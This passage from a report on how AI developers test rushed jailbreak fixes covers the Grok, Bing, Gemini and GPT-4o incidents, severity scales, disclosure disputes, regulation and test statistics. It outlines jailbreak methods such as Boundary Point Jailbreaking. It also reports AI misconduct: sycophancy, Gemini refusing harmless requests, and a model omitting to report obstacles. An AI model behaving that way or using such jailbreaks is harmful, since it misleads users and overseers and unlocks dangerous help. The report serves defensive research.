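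OpenAI made another late change to the same model. After its tests showed that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz judges that this only partly made up the loss. He is also sceptical about the unchanged alignment scores, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, but this argument about the trend does not show that the Codex instructions failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback from users, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company has more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Those complaints cover much more than missing obstacles, so they do not settle whether the instructions worked either.

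### Grok's system prompt, May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people privately in an app and publicly through an account on the social network X. Anyone can read the public replies, so outsiders notice its failures quickly.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt for Grok's public account to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The replies stopped the same day. xAI said on May 15 that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed its code review.

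Undoing the edit needed hardly any testing, since the old prompt had been in use the day before. Preventing another such edit was harder. In February, xAI had already reversed a prompt change that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of its founders said an employee had made that change without asking. After the May incident, the company promised to review every prompt change, publish Grok's prompts and have a team watching for problems around the clock.

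Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic abuse and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update that went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7 caused this. The company switched the account off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours later. That was slow for a company that had promised constant monitoring, although much of the abuse appeared only on the second day.

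xAI's first repair may have missed the cause. On July 8, it deleted a line from the published prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Journalists had already singled out that line. xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions produced the behaviour, and on July 12 it blamed others, which an outdated piece of code had added. They told Grok to reply like a human, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. When an extremist wrote to it, Grok answered in kind. xAI removed the code and reorganised the system around it.

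By then, xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, and the problem soon returned with a different cause. Some users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It did not have one, so it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler" that had followed the publicity about the first failure. It told some users that its surname was "Hitler". The model also looked up Musk's opinions when people asked for its own. xAI announced another change to the prompts on July 15. Replaying the offensive exchanges from the week before would not have caught either fault, because neither depended on a hostile post.

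### Grok's image editing, January 2026

In late December 2025, people on X began using Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, each day without a working fix meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

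X's first restriction, on January 9, let only paying subscribers request images from the public Grok account. The company later said this made it easier to hold abusers accountable, since it knows more about people who pay. The restriction did not change which images Grok would make for subscribers. The British prime minister's office said the restriction turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Reporters also found that nonsubscribers could still edit photographs with other tools on X and in the Grok app.

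On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Ofcom, the British regulator, welcomed the change but kept open the investigation it had begun two days earlier. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

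Reuters then tested the restrictions. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. Rival chatbots refused similar requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in large numbers. These tests cannot establish a failure rate for ordinary use, but the findings show that X had fixed the public account and left the private chatbot largely unchanged.

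X published no test results for either restriction. A test like the one Reuters ran takes a few people a day or two, and X could have run it on each of its products before the announcement. X could also have switched off all editing of photographs of people on the first day and tested a narrower rule while the feature was off. Google had done something similar two years earlier.

### Two older cases: Bing and Gemini

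Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to early users on February 7, 2023. In long conversations, it sometimes became hostile or declared its love for the user, as it did to a *New York Times* columnist. On February 15, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot. It also reported in that post that users had given 71% of answers a thumbs-up, the kind of rating that would later mislead OpenAI. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn.

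Microsoft had usage data on how the limit would affect users. It said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. The evidence that short conversations were safer was rougher, but the limit was easy to loosen. Microsoft raised it to six turns after four days, then in steps to 30 by June, which let the company see whether the strange behaviour returned as conversations got longer.

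Google tuned the image generator in its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people, partly to avoid the failings of older image generators. Gemini then drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. On February 22, 2024, soon after such pictures spread online, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

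Google needed almost no evidence to pause the feature, because a feature that is switched off cannot produce the offending pictures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in late February that it should be back within weeks, but Google didn't begin restoring it until August 28, after 188 days. The restored feature used a new image model and was at first available only to some paying customers. During those six months, nobody could use a feature that had mostly worked, even for ordinary requests such as a picture of a family at dinner.

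### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The publicly known cases probably include too many failures, because journalists write about a fix when the original fault was embarrassing or the fix visibly fails, and seldom when a classifier update quietly stops a jailbreak. The known cases may also leave out some of the worst failures. A jailbreak for weapons instructions may be known only to the developer and the person using it, and neither has much reason to publicise it. Ordinary users could recognise most of the faults here at a glance.

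How much a company publishes also affects how its record looks. OpenAI gave a detailed account of its mistake with GPT-4o, which makes the company easy to criticise. X gave much less evidence for its image restrictions, and the public learned how incomplete they were mainly from reporters who tested them. These cases help show how rushed fixes fail and which checks might have caught the failures in time, but nobody can work out from them what share of rushed fixes fail.

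The table counts the time to the first fix from when the fault reached users, except where it says otherwise.

| Case | Trigger | Time to first fix | Kind of fix | Evidence known to exist beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Hostile and erratic answers in long chats | 10 days after launch | Limit of five turns per chat | Usage data on chat length | Microsoft loosened the limit after four days and then in steps |
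| Gemini, February 2024 | Historically false images of people | About three weeks after launch; days after the outcry | Feature pause | Almost none needed | Images stopped; feature away for 188 days |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophantic update | About two days after full rollout | Prompt edit, then rollback | No published test of the edit; long public use of the old version | Update gone within about five days; concerns about older versions remained |
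| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised prompt edit | Less than a day | Return to the old prompt | Earlier use of that prompt | Replies stopped; new controls did not prevent the July failure |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts after an update | About 16 hours | Account switched off, prompt edits, code removal | Experiments to find the cause, after the shutdown | Posts stopped; related faults appeared in Grok 4 |
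| Grok images, January 2026 | Sexualised edits of real people | About 11 days; 16 to the broader block | Paywall, then a block on some edits | No published tests | Far fewer images on the public account; chatbot still complied |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's jailbreak report | 18 days from suspension to the announced fix | Suspension, then a new classifier | Block rate of over 99% on the reported technique | Model returned; more false positives |
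| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | Before release | Release cancelled | Alignment tests | No public exposure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Failure to report obstacles | At launch | Instructions in Codex | Tests showing substantially fewer omissions | Fault reduced in Codex; effect in real use unclear |

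## How is urgency judged, and who decides?

Public outcry has determined how quickly developers released many well-known fixes, but it is a poor measure of harm because the most dangerous jailbreaks may never become public. Developers need a better measure of severity before they decide how much to test, because severity determines how much harm each extra day of testing allows.

Whether nine days of testing would be harmless or reckless for the invented company depends on what the factory form gets the assistant to reveal. If the assistant only repeats the warning on a bleach bottle, the company can finish its tests. If it gives a method that most chemists could not work out, one more day of exposure may matter more than anything the tests would find. The candidate fix's block rate doesn't show which case applies, so someone has to compare the assistant's answer with what search engines,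 textbooks and rival assistants already provide, and probably show it to a chemist. That takes a few hours, and the company can do it while the engineer builds the fix.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It wanted developers and governments to have common terms for the danger, which they had lacked in June. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies working on the scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

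An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if only some of the model's answers work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.
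- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

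Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good someone must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that needs a very skilled prompter could still produce output that would impress a professional hacker.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level if they think the scores understate the risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another open problem.

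Adding the scores can rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A public, easy and very broad jailbreak with a capability gain of only 1 would total 13. A secret, narrow and difficult one with a capability gain of 4 would total only 4, although the one group that had it might do far more damage with it. An assessor could raise the second rating but not lower the first, so the rule guards against underrating a serious problem but leaves some risk of rushing a fix for a minor one.

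The rule against lowering a level also restrains developers less than it seems to. In the same example, changing the capability gain from 1 to 0 would turn a total of 13 into CJS-0. A developer that wanted a low rating could argue that attackers gained nothing, and would not need to override the result. That argument may be correct, as it seems to have been for the outputs in the Amazon report, but the scale gives outsiders no way to check it unless the developer publishes the comparison.

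Discoverability can change faster than a company can test. If the invented company used a chemical version of the scale, its jailbreak might score 0 for discoverability on Tuesday morning, when only a trustworthy researcher knew about it, and the maximum by noon, when the form was on a public forum. A company that has prepared a fix while the rating was low can release it as soon as the rating rises.

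Attackers may also need less time than raters assume. A score of 0 for "months of specialist work" is safe only if nobody can automate that work. CNAS describes a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with harmful prompts so garbled by random noise that some get past the safeguards, then adjusts an added piece of text to get more of them through, gradually removing the noise until the text works on the ungarbled prompts. The attacker needs only the model's responses, not access to its internal workings. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

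### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, software that a vast number of Java programs use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021, and companies spent weeks hunting for it in their systems.

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how capability gain depends on the date. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and the model finds the flaw, which Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found at the time. The attacker gains a way into systems that nobody knows how to defend, so the jailbreak is rated more severe. In the third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it behaves the same way, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

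Severity ratings therefore go out of date. A fix that was worth shipping overnight in the first week may not justify many false positives a year later, when free tools can do what it blocks. Developers could date each rating and repeat the comparison whenever a strong new model or tool appears. They could then loosen safeguards that no longer keep anything useful from attackers.

One problem with measuring severity this way is that the more widely other companies make dangerous abilities available, the less any one company's jailbreak adds. Five developers with equally weak safeguards could each rate the same jailbreak as harmless because the other four models are also vulnerable. Each would be right that fixing its own model alone would achieve little, but fixing all five might achieve a lot. The problem is smaller when anyone can download a model with the same ability, because no developer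 can then withdraw that ability.

### Rival scales

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They were the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks, its universality, its diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it) and its depth. A deep jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a multi-step task that the model carries out by itself. The CJS scale has no separate axis for depth, though depth matters a lot in hacking, where one answer rarely completes an attack.

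0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting weaknesses in AI models, uses a formula. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score runs from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. The other two terms measure how well the technique transfers to different subjects and how dangerous the output is. All four run from 0 to 1. A jailbreak rated 1 for both transfer and danger scores 10 if it works on every tested model, but 6.65 if it works on only one model out of ten, from one developer out of five.

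| What the scale considers | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks | Danger of the output |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Universality | Transfer between subjects |
| Effort to mount an attack | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion | No separate term |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | No separate term |
| Success over long tasks | No separate axis | Depth | No separate term |
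| Number of developers affected | No separate axis | No separate axis | 40% of the score, with the number of models |

The choice of scale can change which of two jailbreaks ranks as more urgent. When a jailbreak works on every company's models, 0DIN's score goes up because more systems need repair, but the capability gain on the CJS scale may go down because an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. An industry body deciding which problem its members should work on together would want 0DIN's score, while a single developer deciding whether to rush its own fix would learn more from the capability gain.

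In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as similar to the system that software companies use for security flaws, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to the first three CJS axes. A shared rating would let a researcher who reported one jailbreak to four companies compare their answers. It would affect how those companies test a fix only if they tied each grade to a requirement, such as a deadline or a list of tests to complete before deployment.

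### Lessons from software security

For decades, software companies have had to decide which flaws to fix first, and they learned that a severity score was not enough. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which someone answers a few questions about a flaw to reach an action.

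Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how organisations came to rely too heavily on CVSS. The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. One study it cites found that choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. With EPSS, organisations could cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules with SSVC-based ones.

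Log4Shell shows the difference between CVSS and the CJS scale. Its CVSS score has been 10, the maximum, since 2021, because the score measures what the flaw lets an attacker do to an unrepaired server. A jailbreak that gets a model to reveal Log4Shell now rates CJS-0, because the model gives the attacker nothing new. The CJS scale includes some of the context that CVSS lacked, but it does not account for whether anyone is using the jailbreak.

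AI developers are in a good position to find that out. A software company usually cannot see what happens on its customers' machines, so EPSS has to infer attacks from many outside sources of data. A company that runs its own model can search its logs for the reported technique and count the accounts that have tried it. The count will be too low if attackers have reworded the prompts, and it doesn't cover use of a model that people have downloaded. But the invented company could still learn by Tuesday evening whether the form had brought in a few curious visitors or thousands, which would be a better guide to urgency than a general forecast.

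SSVC is probably the best model for AI fixes because it ends in a decision. Its version for software makers has four outcomes: defer the fix, include it in the next scheduled release, release it off schedule, or put everyone available on it immediately. An AI developer could choose among similar outcomes by asking what the jailbreak lets people do that they couldn't already do, whether people are using it, how easily others could copy it, and whether a reversible measure is available. Ordinary software triage has no close equivalent to the last question, but it matters for AI because a developer can often switch off one feature while testing a more precise fix.

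None of the three systems specifies how thoroughly a company must test its repair. They help a security team with a long queue of flaws choose which to fix first, and the usual assumption is that somebody will test the patch in the ordinary way. A developer that borrowed SSVC would have to add its own testing requirements, for example by listing which tests an unscheduled fix may skip.

Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in some products than in others. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can write offensive text, while a jailbroken AI agent with access to a company's servers can delete the company's data. The model's developer may not know which kind of product each customer has built, so a single rating for the jailbreak will suit neither very well.

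### Harms without an attacker

A cyber scale fits some other dangers if experts in those fields rewrite the examples. Capability gain is a sensible measure for biological weapons, where the main worry is that a model could supply knowledge someone could not get elsewhere. It works badly for harms that involve no attacker.

When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, hundreds of millions of people received its flattery without trying to bypass a safeguard. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability mean little when every user gets the harmful behaviour by default. Scoring would stop at capability gain, which would be zero because flattery gives nobody a new tool. The fault would therefore be rated CJS-0, even though it was serious enough for OpenAI to roll back the update.

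When a chatbot gives self-harm advice, the person harmed is the user, and much of the danger may lie in the conversation around the information, if the chatbot agrees with someone's despair night after night or discourages them from talking to their family. A scale based on what people could already find with a search engine would miss this danger. It would rate the chatbot's answer as adding little because information about methods of suicide is available elsewhere.

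Grok's image editing in January 2026 would also rate too low. An assessor might find almost no capability gain because people could already make sexualised pictures of others with photo-editing software, but the damage came from how quick and easy Grok made it.

For harms like these, a developer would do better to estimate how many people encounter the behaviour, how badly it affects each of them, how many are children or in crisis, and whether the harm grows with repeated use. In April 2025, OpenAI could have counted the people encountering the behaviour from its usage data. The other three are difficult to estimate quickly, but rough answers would still have distinguished a chatbot that flatters users from one that overuses bullet points. Barlow (2026) makes the related point in *Beyond CVSS* that CVSS works for bugs with a stable, objectively measurable effect on a system. An AI agent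 can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure.

### The dispute over who rates a jailbreak

In most cases, the company that made the model rates how serious a jailbreak is, chooses the fix and decides when to release it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this gives companies too much control. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. The paper says that even with FAR.AI's connections, developers contest the severity of what researchers report, set the timetable for fixes alone and do not guarantee that they will act.

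Researchers without connections have a harder time getting a response. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and included partly redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who thinks Anthropic has underrated a report, or that its fix does not work, needs permission to say so publicly.

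Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two reasons why a company might underrate a jailbreak. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, and a written record of a serious danger could help someone sue them later. Both reasons are plausible, but the essay supports them with the researchers' experience rather than a count of disputed ratings, and the agreements it criticises make such a count difficult. Researchers also have an incentive to overrate a jailbreak, since a higher rating can bring a larger payment and more attention, so a disagreement alone does not show that the company was wrong.

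The companies' positions differ. Google has said that disclosure programmes are not the right answer for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise of a response. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Each claim can be true of a different fix, since a developer may be able to retrain a classifier overnight but still need months to make the model itself more resistant.

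Anthropic has become more open to outside scrutiny, at least for cyberattacks. Since Fable 5 was suspended, anyone has been able to report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. The programme does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones, which its restrictive non-disclosure agreement still covers.

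Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This could help a company fix a jailbreak before attackers try it on its model, but each member still rates urgency for itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and supports independent assessments. That would give outsiders a larger part in checking developers, but it does not settle who would make the final decision on an urgent fix.

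The US government showed in June 2026 that it could overrule a developer, but not that it would rate a jailbreak more carefully than the developer would. The two sides had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks at the time. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for testing each reported jailbreak, rating it and choosing a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to cutting off public access.

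Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent clearinghouse assign the rating. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would notify every affected developer at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem before making it public, and publish how long each company took. They also suggest a smaller step that companies could take now, which is to allow appeals to an outside expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would have to include that decision in published statistics.

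Resilient Cyber agrees that companies should not own the scale that measures their own models. It would prefer that the scale belong to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so this recommendation deserves some caution, but the argument about conflicts of interest holds whoever owns the scale.

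If a developer had to wait for an independent rating, a clearinghouse that needed three days to convene its experts would add three days of exposure to the most serious jailbreaks. The developer could avoid this delay by assigning a provisional rating within hours and acting on it, and the clearinghouse could check the rating afterwards. The check could not undo a bad decision, but it would create a public record if a company repeatedly rated jailbreaks too low.

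### What the rules require before a fix ships

No law in force in the European Union, California or New York sets an evidence threshold, such as a block rate, a number of test attempts or a limit on false positives, that a developer must meet before changing a safeguard. The laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage severe risks, follow what they have written and report serious incidents to the authorities.

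The EU's rules come closest to regulating the change itself. The AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer keeps a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that explanation has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change, but after an incident it has a reasonable time.

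Most rushed fixes could probably ship without that advance update. A retrained classifier that blocks more requests normally strengthens the case that a model is safe. Further training is more likely to trigger the requirement because it can alter the model's abilities and behaviour. A change that loosens a safeguard, such as Anthropic's biology update in August 2026, is also more likely to trigger it. This division is sensible for dangerous misuse, but it gives less protection against a hasty classifier that blocks medical questions, because the chapter is about large-scale risks and a blocked question is rarely one.

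California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A new classifier or system prompt probably wouldn't require a report, because it leaves the trained model unchanged. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. A company may therefore release a fix for a weapons jailbreak with little evidence, but it could break the law by announcing that the fix works when it knows otherwise.

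New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could specify what evidence a company must keep when it changes a safeguard in a hurry, and an auditor could then check whether the company kept it.

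Company frameworks mostly address when a model needs safeguards, not how well a developer must test a replacement when part of that protection fails. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer defines a dangerous level of ability, tests whether its model has reached it and adds safeguards if it has.

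In 2025, the leading companies' safety frameworks let the companies judge urgency themselves. Google DeepMind's required an internal governance body to approve the safety case for a model with dangerous abilities before general release, and allowed the company to update safeguards afterwards. OpenAI's had an internal advisory group review safeguards and advise the company's leaders. Anthropic's required the company to find and repair jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from meaningfully helping anyone cause a catastrophe. That requirement sets a standard for speed, but a developer could meet it with a fix that blocked far too many harmless requests.

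The companies have since expanded their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions. Following the rules would not fix these problems either. METR (2025) wrote a sample policy based mainly on the EU code, with some material from SB 53, and said it did not believe the policy would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

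## What must tests show before a fix is released?

A developer has no outside standard to follow, so it has to decide what its tests must show. When it releases a fix, it relies on four claims: that the fix stops the reported jailbreak, stops variants, leaves harmless use alone, and causes no new harm. Good results on one claim do little to support the others, and some claims take much longer to check. The company with the factory form could check within minutes whether its fix stopped the reported jailbreak, but it could never fully establish that the fix caused no new harm.

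### The reported jailbreak

To test a fix, the engineer has to send the reported prompt many times and count how often the harmful answer gets through. One refusal proves little, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. A fix that blocks the harmful answer only 80% of the time would probably still look successful on a single try.

How many tries the engineer needs depends on the block rate the company wants to demonstrate. If the fix blocked exactly 99% of tries, its chance of blocking n in a row would be 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at 299 tries. If it blocks all 299, the company can be 95% confident that the true block rate is above 99%. A single miss raises the number of tries needed for the same confidence by more than half.

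| Block rate to demonstrate | Tries needed with no misses | Tries needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The company has to choose the number of tries before it starts. If it keeps adding tries after a miss until the total looks good, these figures no longer apply. Judging results as they arrive requires a different calculation. Sending one prompt 299 times takes minutes on a system that answers in seconds, so even a rushed fix can be tested this way. The company should run the test on every product that uses the model, because X's image restrictions in January 2026 worked on Grok's public account while the private chatbot kept complying with the restricted requests.

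Developers usually use another language model to decide which answers count as misses, and its mistakes can matter more than the number of tries. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated grader against 600 responses that people had labelled. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and failed to detect 23.6% of successful ones. With that grader, even a perfect fix would seem to let 2.3% of attacks through, so developers could not demonstrate a 99% block rate.

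People can correct the false alarms by rereading the few answers the grader flagged. The missed jailbreaks are harder to find because they are among the hundreds of answers marked safe. If the invented company's grader missed 23.6% of harmful answers, the company would need 391 clean tries instead of 299. The FAR.AI grader did worst in biology, where it missed about a third of successful attacks. So for the toxic gas, it would be worth having a chemist read a sample of the answers marked safe.

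### Variants of the jailbreak

Anyone who finds a published jailbreak blocked will probably change it and try again. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts. The underlying technique can still work after those prompts are blocked.

A developer can prepare for this by generating its own variants, as Anthropic did in 2025. The approach comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which studied how much protection a developer could build from a handful of observed attacks. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, used six known jailbreaking methods and three language models, each behind a filter that screened incoming prompts.

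For each method, the researchers produced three sets of attacks, each aimed at a different 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied examples for a defence to learn from. The second used the same method on new requests. The third used an altered version of the method, to imitate an attacker who changes a jailbreak after the developer fixes it. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 more attacks in the style of the observed examples, a step the researchers call jailbreak proliferation.

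They compared five defences that used this material.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same methods, much weaker on altered ones |
| Guard fine-tuning | The developer trains the filter further on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best on both |
| Embedding | A simple statistical classifier sorts prompts by numerical summaries of their content | Much weaker on altered methods |
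| Guard few-shot | The filter sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt | Lost less on altered methods than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | The system adds text to the user's prompt to neutralise an attack | Sometimes better on altered methods; gained little from extra examples |

With one observed example of each method, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same methods and more than 15 on altered versions. A developer who tested only attacks like those used in training would have overestimated the improvement about sixteenfold. Much of the improvement came from the generated attacks. Without them, the fine-tuned filter still let through about 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when trained on the full 1,000 generated attacks per method.

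The researchers wrote even the altered attacks themselves, before anyone had seen the defences. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a developer builds its fixes may design new methods to get around them. They also think a rapid fix is a poor safeguard when one harmful answer can do serious damage, as it could with the factory form.

In later work, people tried to break live safeguards. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions by offering outsiders rewards for breaking them. They gave the attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with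 at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system, which sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
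| Production system, which adds a probe of the main model's internal computations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per attempt, after attackers had spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. But at the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The way the production system works gives good reason to think it may well be safer, but these counts leave some doubt. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

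Test results also depend on who attacks the system. In the rewards programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. Experts working outside the programme found such jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who looked only at the programme's 569,000 attempts would have overestimated the system's strength.

### Why test results overstate certainty

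The figure of 299 tries assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Sending the same prompt repeatedly comes close to this, because the variation comes from the model's own randomness. But if a language model writes 1,000 variants of the factory form, most will share the features that the classifier has learned to recognise. Once the classifier has blocked a few, it will probably block the rest, so the later tests add little information.

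Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a test set contains n prompts in equal groups of m similar prompts, its effective size is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a group resemble one another, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the hypothetical company generates 100 versions of each of ten different attacks. If ρ is 0.1, its 1,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 92 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much as 20. Even blocking all 20 of 20 independent prompts shows only that the block rate is above about 86%.

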